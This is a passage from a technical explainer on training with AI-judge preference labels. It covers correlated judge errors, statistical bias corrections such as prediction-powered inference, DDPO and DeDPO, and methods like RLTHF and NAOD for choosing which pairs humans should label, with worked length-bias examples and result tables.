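$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. The ten open judges have 3.5 effective votes, and the three frontier judges have 1.4. The number of effective votes describes how precisely the votes measure an average, and a higher number doesn't always mean more accurate labels. A panel of six frontier and five open judges had 3.8 effective votes and was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench pairs, but the three frontier judges alone were right on 93.3%. On a safety dataset where the frontier judges were less accurate, the mixed panel scored higher than the three frontier judges, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

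Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar overlap among nine judges from seven model families. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had already labelled. On one set of 1,000 items, all nine agreed on 319 and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been unrelated, about 0.02% would have been wrong. A developer who keeps only the pairs on which every AI judge agrees will therefore keep many shared mistakes, which will look like the most reliable labels in the set.

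More elaborate ways of counting the votes made little difference. Weighting each judge's vote by its accuracy, or estimating each judge's pattern of errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine judges with unrelated errors. Using different companies' models didn't help much either, since the two judges in each of the three most similar pairs came from different companies. On RewardBench, the best single judge scored 95.5% and the panel scored 92.7%, though a developer needs human labels to identify the best judge.

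Voting still helps compared with a typical judge. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that, on harmful posts about US elections, majority votes among AI judges generally agreed better with crowdworkers' consensus than single judges did, especially when the judges came from different model families, though satire remained difficult. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), taking a majority across AI models raised their agreement with people by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Taking a majority across people raised it by 0.08. Voting removes some of the random error in either group, but not the errors that its members share.

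Panels of people may provide more independent votes than panels of AI judges. Kohli estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for panels of ten people, about twice the figure for the nine AI judges. Kohli drew each person's label at random from the 100 collected for the item, so the estimate can't capture biases shared by a particular group of labellers. These panels were also all human, and Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels would do better than AI ones.

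Human votes are less independent if people see the AI's verdict first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this on a subjective labelling task with groups of five crowdworkers. When the workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap between their majority labels and GPT-4's rose by at least 40%. The five were also significantly more likely to be unanimous when the suggestions were already filled in. A developer who measured the AI judge against these labels would overestimate its accuracy, and a majority vote that included the judge would partly count its opinion twice.

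Labellers can still use search engines and other aids, which improved the Skywork team's human labels. Looking up a claim can correct an error that the person and the judge would otherwise share. It is safer to hide the judge's verdict until the person has voted, and to let people check facts with sources that don't indicate which answer is better.

### What developers have disclosed

Most of the published detail comes from open projects, and the disclosed sets differ in what people contribute as well as in how much.

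In Skywork-Reward-V2, the volume of data mattered much less than human-guided checking. In an early version of the project, Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs to the training set, and the new reward model was no better than the one they had started from. A model trained on about 290,000 pairs from the checked set beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large. Adding millions of unchecked AI labels did not bring the model closer to the benchmarks' labels, as the pooled target would suggest if the AI labels shared a bias.

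*EnGRICH* (2026), a research project on judges that explain their verdicts, uses 60,000 pairs covering general assistance, maths, code, safety, instruction following and writing. All have preference labels, and 12,000 also have critiques derived from what people wrote. The 20% human share is therefore the share of pairs with these critiques, not a share of the labels, so the formula for pooled votes doesn't apply. Unlike a label, a critique can show why a person objected to a response, for example because it was padded.

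*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the open model of that name, describes preference pairs from two automatic sources, a GPT judge and a rule that treats a stronger model's answer as better than a weaker model's. The developers began with about 100,000 pairs and tested changes to the mix of prompts. Adding more code prompts lowered the model's scores on code, and larger training sets didn't always produce better models, so they tuned the number of pairs. They also controlled for length in the preference data because a development model trained without this control gave longer answers that were harder to read.

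## Correcting the training loss with a small human sample

Adding 500 human labels to 9,500 AI labels barely changes what a policy learns, because 95% of the labels still come from the AI judge. A developer can get more from the same 500 labels by using them to measure the judge's error and remove it from the training loss. Statisticians developed this approach for studies with a few careful measurements and many easily obtained predictions.

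### Subtracting the judge's average error

The subtraction used earlier to correct the judge's 70% is an old method from survey sampling. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to predictions from any machine-learning model.

In the running example, let $\hat z$ be 1 when the judge prefers the longer answer and 0 when it prefers the shorter one, and let $z$ record people's preference in the same way. The estimated share of pairs in which people prefer the longer answer is

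$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI label only}} \hat z \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both labels}} (\hat z - z)$$

where $N$ is 9,500 and $n$ is 500. The judge's 70% minus its average error of 10 points gives 60%.

This works even if the judge is bad. A judge that always chose the longer answer would have a rate of 100% and an average error of 42 points, so the estimate would be 58%, the same as from the human labels alone.

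The 60% also equals $58\% + (70\% - 68\%)$. The 58% is how often people chose the longer answer on the shared pairs, and the AI labels add only the last 2 points. The judge chose the longer answer slightly more often in the large set than on the shared pairs, which suggests that people would too.

### How many human labels the judge is worth

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that results from chance in sampling. For the corrected estimate, it depends on the variance of the judge's errors on the shared pairs (0.19, as calculated earlier) and the variance of its verdicts on the rest ($0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$):

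$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19}{500} + \frac{0.21}{9500}} \approx 0.020$$

That is 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the human labels alone. To reach 2.0 without the judge, a developer would need about 1.2 times as many human labels. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 shared pairs, so a million more AI labels would hardly reduce it.

A more accurate judge would help much more. Suppose the judge and people disagreed on only 10% of pairs, and the judge chose the longer answer in all of them. The gap would still be 10 points, but the standard error would fall to 1.4 points, making the corrected estimate as precise as one from about 2.4 times as many human labels alone. With a less accurate judge, the correction can reduce precision. If the gap stayed at 10 points but the judge and people disagreed on more than about 24% of pairs, the corrected estimate would be less precise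 than one from the same human labels alone.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) addresses this by giving the AI labels a weight $\lambda$. In the running example the estimate becomes $58\% + \lambda(70\% - 68\%)$, so a $\lambda$ of 0 ignores the judge and a $\lambda$ of 1 gives the full subtraction. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's, and here it is about 0.59.

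| | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels alone | 70% | 0.5 points | None, since the bias remains |
| Human labels alone | 58% | 2.2 points | 500 |
| Full subtraction | 60% | 2.0 points | About 600 |
| Subtraction with the best weight | 59% | 1.8 points | About 750 |

The last figure is close to the maximum of about 765 that Dorner and colleagues' formula gives. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) uses the same relationship to plan sample sizes. The judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of roughly $\rho^2$, which is 35% in the running example, so about 330 human labels plus the judge would be as precise as 500 without it.

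The weighted method works less well with small samples, because the developer has to estimate the best weight from the same human labels, which adds noise. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, this noise can outweigh the benefit when the correlation is weak. If the correlation is zero, the weighted method is always worse than using human labels alone. The problem should be minor with 500 labels and a correlation of 0.59, but could matter if the developer splits the 500 among ten types of prompt.

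### Putting the correction into DPO

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the full subtraction to the DPO loss and call the result Debiased DPO, or DDPO. If $\ell(z)$ is the DPO loss on a pair with label $z$, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DDPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI label only}} \ell(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both labels}} w_i\big[\ell(\hat z_i) - \ell(z_i)\big]$$

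The first part is ordinary DPO on the judge's labels. The bracket is the change in loss on a shared pair when the judge's label replaces the human one. The weight $w_i$ is 1 if the same model wrote all the answers.

The bracket is zero on pairs where the judge and people agree, so the correction in the running example comes entirely from the 100 disagreements. It makes the longer answer less likely in 75 of them and more likely in the other 25.

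If a policy could detect only which answer was longer, training on this loss would stop at $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.60$, a lead of 0.41 points for the longer answer. Pooling the labels without a correction would give a lead of 0.82, and human labels alone would give 0.32. DDPO thus removes most of the judge's excess preference for length with only 500 human labels.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, train image models with a nearly identical loss and show that it amounts to ordinary training with altered labels. A pair with only an AI label keeps that label. A pair with both gets the label

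$$\hat z + \frac{n+N}{n}(z - \hat z)$$

With 500 shared pairs out of 10,000, the multiplier is 20. If the judge chose the longer answer and people chose the shorter one, the label is $1 - 20 = -19$. In the opposite case it is 20. The labels average 59.9% over all 10,000 pairs. But a label of −19 keeps pushing the policy no matter how far the lead has already moved, so the loss has no lower bound. A careless human label also counts 20 times if the judge judged the pair correctly.

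### Corrections that use less human data

If the judge's errors were random, a developer would need to know only how common they were. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Robust DPO, which assumes that each label has the same chance $\epsilon$ of being flipped:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(\hat z) - \epsilon\,\ell(1-\hat z)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

Random flips pull every preference towards 50%, so this loss pushes preferences away from 50%. The judge in the running example therefore moves the wrong way. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, its 70% preference for longer answers becomes $(0.70 - 0.20)/0.60$, or 83%, which is further from people's 58%.

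Removing the judge's preference for length altogether would overcorrect, since people also like longer answers to some extent. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found that longer summaries on SummEval tended to get higher human scores, and that removing the judge's length preference lowered its success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. Removing it helped on LLMBar, where people didn't share the judge's preference. The paper therefore recommends checking against trusted labels before removing a preference.

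### When another model wrote the answers

Human labels often come from an older dataset, with answers from a different model. The judge's errors on those answers may not match its errors on the new ones. DDPO adjusts for this by weighting each shared pair:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{AI}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{H}}(y_1 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{AI}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{H}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

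Here $\pi_{\mathrm{AI}}$ is the model that wrote the AI-labelled answers and $\pi_{\mathrm{H}}$ is the model that wrote the human-labelled ones. A pair gets a weight of 4 if $\pi_{\mathrm{AI}}$ is twice as likely as $\pi_{\mathrm{H}}$ to write each of its answers, and a weight of 1/4 if it is half as likely to write each. The weights adjust only for differences between answers to the same prompt, so they can't correct for a human sample that covers different kinds of prompt from the AI-labelled data.

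### What limits the error

Xia and colleagues prove a limit on how far a policy trained with DDPO can fall short of the best possible one, judged by the average score people would give its answers. Up to an unspecified constant, the limit is

$$\frac{1}{\beta c}\left[\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert \hat w - w\rVert\right]$$

where $v$ measures how flexible the policy is and $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree.

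- $\sqrt{v/N}$ reflects the limited number of AI labels. Collecting four times as many halves it.
- $\sqrt{v\nu/n}$ reflects the limited human sample. Halving the disagreement reduces it as much as doubling the human labels.
- $\sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert \hat w - w\rVert$ reflects errors in the estimated weights $\hat w$. It is zero if the same model wrote all the answers, or if the developer knows the exact probabilities.

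The factor in front shows that a small $\beta$, meaning a weak penalty for leaving the starting model, magnifies every source of error.

Xia and colleagues interpret the middle term as a gain in effective sample size. When $\nu = 0.2$, the term is as small as it would be with 2,500 human labels and $\nu = 1$. Comparing this gain with the much smaller factor of 1.2 calculated above is misleading. In the running example, the judge's errors have a variance of 0.19 per pair, only slightly below the 0.24 for human labels alone. The limit shows how the error shrinks with more data and a better judge, but not how many human labels the judge can replace.

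The limit's absolute size is also of little use. The constant $c$ can be no larger than the starting model's probability of the least likely answer. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a 50% chance, the probability of the whole answer is about $10^{-60}$. $c$ can then be no larger than that, and dividing by it makes the limit enormous.

Nor can better judging always bring $\nu$ close to zero, because people disagree with one another on many pairs.

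### DIPO and double robustness

DDPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a single score. The paper's other method, Debiased Identity Preference Optimisation (DIPO), drops this assumption. It trains the policy to increase how often people would prefer its answers to the starting model's.

During training, the policy and the starting model write new answers, and the judge estimates how often the policy's are better. DIPO then subtracts the judge's estimated bias:

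$$\hat P(\pi) = \text{judge's estimate} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat z_i - z_i)\,\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{H}}(y_1 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{H}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if people prefer $y_1$, and $\hat z_i$ is 1 if the judge does. A shared pair counts heavily if the policy is likely to write $y_1$ and the starting model is likely to write $y_2$. The full method also swaps the roles of the two answers and averages the results.

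This estimate is doubly robust, meaning it approaches the right value as data grow if either the judge's probabilities or the weights are correct. If the judge's probabilities match people's, its errors average to zero on every kind of pair, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the weights are correct, DIPO can use the shared pairs to estimate the judge's bias on the comparisons that matter and subtract it. When both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors, so two errors of 10% contribute roughly 1%. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) had already combined a preference model with weights in this way.

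If a developer's own model wrote the human-labelled answers, the developer can calculate the weights exactly, and DIPO can then tolerate a biased judge. But the proof that DIPO is more precise than human labels alone assumes that the judge's error shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows. A judge with a lasting preference for long answers doesn't meet that condition.

### Results against plain mixing

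To test DDPO, Xia and colleagues took sets of correct labels and flipped 40% at random to imitate an AI judge. They then restored the correct labels on a random 20% of the pairs. For those pairs, DDPO used both the simulated AI label and the correct one. They compared DDPO with ordinary DPO trained on the mixed labels and with DPO trained on fully correct labels. The policies were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

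The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment in which a weak model supplied the AI labels. All figures are win rates, with temperature 0.1 for summaries and dialogue.

| Task | Source of correct labels | Scored by | DPO, mixed labels | DDPO | DPO, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-4o-mini | Sentiment classifier | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | People | GPT-4o-mini | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
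| Dialogue | People | GPT-4o-mini | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak model as judge | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

On summaries and dialogue with flipped labels, DDPO closed about 90% of the gap between training on mixed labels and training on fully correct ones. But random flips are a poor imitation of an AI judge. In the running example, they would lower the human labels' preference for longer answers from 58% to 52%, whereas the real judge raises it to 68%. The main experiments therefore show that DDPO can cope with heavy random noise, but they don't show that it can remove a systematic bias.

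Xia and colleagues also don't report the results of training only on the 20% of pairs with restored labels. That comparison matters because a judge that is wrong at random on 40% of pairs provides very little information. If a developer used such a judge to estimate a preference on which people split evenly, with the paper's proportions, the full subtraction would be only about as precise as using 54% of the human labels and no judge. The best weight for the AI labels would be 0.16, but DDPO gives them a weight of 1.

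Training a language model is more complicated than estimating a single percentage, so this doesn't prove that training on the restored labels alone would have done better. But the results at higher temperatures, where the models' answers are more varied, also suggest that a fifth of the correct labels may have been enough. DDPO scored 63.9% on summaries and 68.7% on dialogue, slightly above the 62.1% and 68.5% from training with every label correct.

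The weak-judge experiment is more realistic because the errors come from a model. Qwen3-1.7B supplied the AI labels and agreed with Qwen3-30B on 62% of pairs. DDPO again beat plain mixing, but closed only 60% of the gap at temperature 0.1 and 53% at 0.7. The paper doesn't report the direction of the weak model's errors. No people took part in the experiment. Qwen3-30B also scored the finished policies, so the experiment tests whether DDPO can recover one model's preferences.

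DIPO's results were more mixed. DIPO needs labels on new answers, so AI models replaced human labellers throughout. The table gives win rates for summaries at temperature 0.1. IPO is the same method without the correction, and "sampled IPO" is an existing version that trains on a fixed dataset. DIPO+ gives extra weight to the trusted labels.

| | 40% of labels flipped | AI judge with 78% agreement |
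|---|---|---|
| IPO, mixed labels | 66.2% | 77.6% |
| Sampled IPO | 73.1% | 76.7% |
| DIPO | 71.7% | 79.0% |
| DIPO+ | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| IPO, all labels trusted | 85.3% | 84.3% |

With flipped labels, DIPO did worse than sampled IPO, which doesn't correct for bias. In the other column, which is closer to the running example of a judge that agrees with people on 80% of pairs, DIPO beat plain mixing by only 1.4 points. DIPO+ beat DIPO in both tests, which fits the earlier calculation that a noisy judge should get less weight.

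### Image models with real human labels

*DeDPO* used real human labels. Pham and colleagues took 5,000 image pairs from each of two human preference datasets, kept the human labels on 1,250 and replaced the labels on the other 3,750 with ones from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images. They also trained on the 1,250 human labels alone. The scores below come from PickScore, a model trained to predict which image people will prefer. SD1.5 and SDXL are the image models.

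| | 1,250 human labels only | Plain mixing | DeDPO | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiFA dataset, SD1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| FiFA dataset, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| HPDv2 dataset, SD1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| HPDv2 dataset, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

DeDPO beat human labels alone in all four cases and beat plain mixing in three. The scores varied by about 0.01 across 15 test runs with different random seeds, so the gains on FiFA are unlikely to be due to chance. On HPDv2, 5,000 human labels did little or no better than 1,250, so that dataset left less room for improvement.

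The judge, Qwen, matched human choices on about 80% of a held-out sample. Where they differed, Qwen favoured images that kept to the requested artistic style, while people often chose the more photorealistic image even if it ignored part of the prompt. Pham and colleagues identified this pattern by examining examples and did not measure how large the bias was.

To compare these errors with random ones, the team replaced Qwen's labels with human labels after flipping 20% of them at random. With SD1.5 on FiFA, DeDPO's score fell to 21.72, slightly below the 21.76 from human labels alone. This adds to the doubt about Xia and colleagues' main experiments, which flipped twice as many labels and lacked a comparison with human labels alone.

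One result suggests that better information about preferences may not explain all of DeDPO's gains. CLIP, an older image model, agreed with people only about half the time, no better than guessing. Yet when DeDPO used CLIP's labels to train SD1.5 on FiFA, it scored 21.90, almost the same as with Qwen's labels. In the other three cases, CLIP's labels gave no improvement over human labels alone, as the theory predicts. The gain with SD1.5 on FiFA may have come from training on more images or from the larger pushes that the altered labels produce.

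Pham and colleagues also held the human sample at about 1,200 pairs and increased the AI-labelled set from 3,800 to 98,800. DeDPO's score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96, while plain mixing peaked at 21.82 and then fell to 21.69. With the correction, extra AI labels did little harm but brought almost no benefit, as expected when the human sample is the main source of uncertainty.

As in Xia and colleagues' experiments, no people rated the trained models' output. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared images for 200 prompts and chose DeDPO's images over those from plain mixing in 76–78% of comparisons on overall preference and visual appeal. Gemini could share some of Qwen's preferences, so the finding needs to be tested with human raters.

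### When developers can use the correction

The judge must label the same pairs that people labelled. A developer who combines an old human-labelled dataset with new AI-labelled pairs can't measure the judge's error until the judge has also labelled the old pairs. At the rate of about a cent per pair that Banerjee and colleagues paid for AI labels, labelling 500 pairs would cost about $5. The judge's model and instructions must stay the same for both sets, because a correction measured on one judge may not work for another.

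As when testing a tuned judge, the developer can't measure the judge's error on the same human labels used to fit it, or the correction would be too small. Splitting the labels in half avoids this, but leaves fewer labels for both fitting the judge and measuring its error. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, rotate the split instead. With 500 labelled pairs, for example, a developer could fit the judge on 400, measure its errors on the other 100, and repeat with a different 100 each time until every pair has been used once for testing. They found this consistently more precise than setting aside part of the labels for training.

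The human sample must represent the pairs that need correcting, as it did in the earlier measurements of the judge's error. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work assumes earlier answers don't influence which comparisons people label next, although newer methods relax this assumption. Even a random sample may contain too few chemistry questions, for example, to correct the judge well on chemistry.

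Finally, the answers people label must resemble the ones the policy will learn from. Weights can adjust for moderate differences, but they grow quickly with the length of the answers. If one model gives each token a probability 5% higher than another does, the ratio of their probabilities for a 200-token answer is about 17,000, and for two such answers it is about 300 million. A handful of pairs would then determine the correction. DIPO limits extreme weights to prevent this, but the limits can leave some of the judge's bias in place. Xia and colleagues' DDPO experiments don't test the weights, since the pairs with restored labels came from the same pool as the rest. Developers can avoid the problem by having people label a random sample of the pairs they plan to train on.

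## Choosing which comparisons people should label

If people label a random sample of pairs, most of the human budget goes to pairs that the judge already gets right. In the running example, four-fifths of the human labels only confirmed the judge's. Suppose the developer can afford another 500 human labels for the remaining 9,500 pairs. Labelling a second random sample would correct about 100 of the judge's mistakes. If the developer could instead find 500 pairs on which the judge is wrong 40% of the time, labelling those would correct 200.

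Developers can choose pairs at random, choose pairs the judge probably got wrong, or choose pairs where a wrong label would change the policy most. The last two methods can select different pairs. For example, a judge may often be wrong about which of two similar poems is better, but correcting those labels would hardly change how the policy writes.

About 1,900 of the 9,500 AI labels are wrong, so even 200 corrections would leave about 1,700 errors. Choosing pairs carefully therefore helps mainly when the corrections also improve a model's labels on pairs that nobody checked.

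One rule is to send people the pairs on which the judge gives each answer a probability near 50%. These include pairs where the judge lacks a fact that a person could look up, but also pairs on which people themselves split evenly, where one person's label is little better than a random choice. The Skywork team found many evenly split pairs in their data, so Liu and colleagues had annotators start with objective, uncontroversial pairs. As a result, their human labels provide less information about matters of taste.

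### HyPER: predicting which mixture will work

HyPER, a method from the research institute Ai2, chooses a whole mixture of human and AI labels instead of ranking pairs one by one. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, describes how it works:

1. The team collected MultiPref, a set of more than 10,000 pairs with labels from both crowdworkers and GPT-4.
2. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the two sources and recorded each model's score on RewardBench.
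3. They fitted a formula that predicts this score from the kinds of pairs that people labelled, such as how many had long prompts or similar answers.
4. For a new dataset, the system generates many possible mixtures, predicts a score for each, and picks the best.

The formula is a quadratic regression, so the predicted benefit of human labels can rise and then fall. For example, it might predict a gain from sending people the first 500 long prompts and a loss after 2,000.

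On MultiPref, a mixture of human and AI labels, about 37% of them human, gave a better reward model than human labels alone. Miranda reports similar patterns on other preference datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns, possibly because GPT-4 can judge responses to simple prompts well, while the most complex prompts are as hard for people as for the AI judge.

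These reward-model gains may not carry over to policies, as the PaLM 2 experiments showed, and Miranda reports no trained policies. The method also selects mixtures by their predicted RewardBench scores, and they were then tested on RewardBench, which gives them an advantage over mixtures chosen for other purposes.

A developer with 500 human labels could not repeat the procedure, because fitting the formula takes many reward models and thousands of pairs labelled by both humans and AI. The developer could reuse Ai2's formula, but it reflects GPT-4's mistakes, and another judge may need human labels on different prompts.

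### RLTHF: sending suspect labels to people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for individual mistakes instead. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Targeted Human Feedback, rests on the idea that a wrong label often conflicts with the pattern in the other labels:

1. An AI judge labels every pair.
2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels. For each pair, the developer then subtracts the score of the answer the judge rejected from the score of the one it chose.
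3. A large positive gap means that the reward model strongly agrees with the label, which is then usually right. A small or negative gap makes the label suspect.
4. The developer reverses the labels with the most negative gaps without asking anyone, and sends the next most suspect pairs to people.
5. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with larger gaps. The more doubtful AI labels are left out.
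6. After several rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset for DPO.

Xu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of 161,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on TL;DR, a set of 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4o's labels were right 74.7% of the time on HH-RLHF. With human labels on 6% of the pairs, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy. On TL;DR, human labels on 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. They conclude that RLTHF matches full human labelling with 6–7% of the effort.

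These experiments don't show that 6–7% of real human labels would be enough, because Xu and colleagues changed many of the labels they treated as human. They recruited no annotators and took the labels from the existing datasets. Because both datasets contain many labelling errors, they trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They then used the altered labels as the truth in every experiment. Labels that already fit one reward model are easier for another to learn than people's actual choices, and producing them took the full set of human labels. Even the 6–7% shares amount to roughly 9,700 and 6,500 labels, many more than 500.

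The team also trained policies with DPO. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each policy's answers to those the same model gave before DPO. With 4,000 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
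| All human labels, altered | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF did best on both datasets, but choosing the right pairs may not be the reason. Its final reward model relabelled every pair, whereas the random baseline mixed human labels with GPT-4o's. In another experiment, people labelled the suspect pairs, but the team neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful AI ones. Five rounds of this raised reward model accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8% on HH-RLHF, while the full method reached 87.7%. On TL;DR, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 76.0%, compared with 83.7% for the full method. Targeting thus did little without repetition and filtering. The paper doesn't test random human labels with those same steps, which would show how much targeting adds to them.

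RLTHF can also miss a systematic bias, because a reward model trained on the judge's labels learns that bias too. In the running example, a reward model that could detect only which answer is longer would treat every choice of the shorter answer as suspect. On the shared pairs, the judge was wrong in 25 of its 160 choices of the shorter answer (16%) and 75 of its 340 choices of the longer answer (22%), so people would be checking the group with fewer errors. Automatically reversing the most suspect labels would strengthen the preference for longer answers.

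A real reward model detects more than length, so the problem would be less extreme. In RLTHF, people also check a few of the safest-looking labels before the first round, but these make up less than 0.1% of the dataset, which is fewer than ten pairs in the running example.

### Pairs that would change the policy

Some labels teach a model more than others even when all of them are correct. Suppose a reward model has to learn how much people value one quality, such as length. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information from one label is

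$$I = p(1-p)\,x^2$$

where $p$ is the probability that people prefer the first answer and $x$ is how much the two answers differ in that quality. A pair with $p = 50\%$ gives about five times as much information as one with $p = 95\%$ and the same difference in length, because the result of the second is nearly certain in advance.

How the policy uses the information also matters. An error in the value of length will change which answer a model writes to a prompt if its possible answers vary greatly in length, but an error in the value of a quality they all share equally, such as politeness, won't.

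In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) propose generating many answers to each prompt for DPO and labelling only the pairs whose labels should most improve the final policy, since generating answers is much cheaper than labelling them. They prove upper and lower bounds on the gap between that policy and the best one, and both bounds depend on the chosen pairs through the same measure of information. In simulations and in DPO experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogue data, their method made better use of a fixed number of labels than common selection rules did. The theory assumes that labels follow human preferences, so it doesn't cover a biased AI judge.

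### A calibrated judge can become biased again

When an AI judge labels the selected pairs, selection can bring back a bias that calibration appeared to remove. Suppose a developer has rescaled the judge's probabilities on a random sample. On 1,000 pairs, the judge now gives the longer answer a 60% chance of being preferred, and people prefer it 60% of the time. Half of the pairs are writing prompts, where people prefer the longer answer 70% of the time, and half are factual questions, where they prefer it 50% of the time. The judge is 10 points too low on the writing prompts and 10 points too high on the factual questions, so its errors cancel across the 1,000 pairs.

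Now suppose a selection rule picks 100 of these pairs, 90 of them factual, because the answers to factual questions differ more. People prefer the longer answer in $0.9 \times 50\% + 0.1 \times 70\% = 52\%$ of the selected pairs, but the judge still prefers it in 60%. Its labels now overstate people's preference for longer answers by 8 percentage points, although neither the judge nor people's preferences have changed.

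Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, give a general formula for this effect. In the example it reduces to

$$\text{bias on selected pairs} = \text{bias on random pairs} + \mathbb{E}\big[(\omega - 1)\,\delta\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the judge's error on a pair, $\omega$ is how often the rule selects that kind of pair relative to random sampling, and the average is over random pairs. Factual questions have $\delta = +10$ points and $\omega = 1.8$, while writing prompts have $\delta = -10$ points and $\omega = 0.2$. Each half contributes 4 points, for the total of 8. Checking calibration separately for writing and factual prompts would reveal the problem here, but a developer can't check every difference that might affect which pairs a rule selects.

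### NAOD: allowing for the judge's bias

Du and colleagues' method, Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design (NAOD), accounts for the AI judge's bias when choosing which pairs the judge should label. People label a separate sample that NAOD doesn't select, so the method helps a developer use a budget for AI labels well alongside a fixed set of human labels.

NAOD assumes that human preferences depend on one set of features and that the judge's preferences depend on those features plus some extra ones. Suppose people care only about accuracy, while the judge also favours longer answers. When the more accurate answer is longer, the judge's log-odds of choosing it are 1.5, which is the accuracy effect plus the length effect. When the more accurate answer is shorter, the log-odds are 0.5, which is the accuracy effect minus the length effect. The accuracy effect is therefore 1.0 and the length effect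 0.5. Labels from only the first kind of pair could not separate the two effects, no matter how many the judge provided.

The general calculation is

$$I_{\text{eff}} = A - C D^{-1} C^{\top}$$

where $A$ is the information about human preferences that the labels would contain if the judge's bias were known, $D$ is the information about the bias, and $C$ measures how far the two overlap. NAOD chooses the set of pairs that should leave the smallest loss in the policy after this subtraction. Du and colleagues compared it with Target-info, a design that uses $A$ alone but is otherwise the same. In a simple theoretical case with equal numbers of human and judge labels, the expected loss under Target-info is two to three times as large, because it selects only pairs on which bias and preference look alike.

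The team then tested NAOD on almost 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons with stored verdicts from 17 older open models. They tried budgets of 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. In the table, regret is the loss from using the fitted reward instead of a reference reward fitted to a large set of human labels.

| How the judge's pairs were chosen | Regret (thousandths) | Agreement with held-out human choices |
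|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Where the model was least certain | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Target-info | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD's average regret was 29.1% lower than Target-info's and 59% lower than with random choice. Its agreement with people was only 0.05 points higher than with random choice, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Du and colleagues point out that agreement changes only when a prediction crosses 50%, so it can miss improvements in the probabilities. But the team calculated regret from the policy that each reward would produce and did not train a language model, so it is unknown whether anyone would notice the difference in a trained policy's answers.

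Choosing the pairs the model was least certain about gave worse results than collecting no new labels. This is evidence against using uncertainty alone to select pairs for a biased judge, though it doesn't show what would happen if people labelled those pairs.

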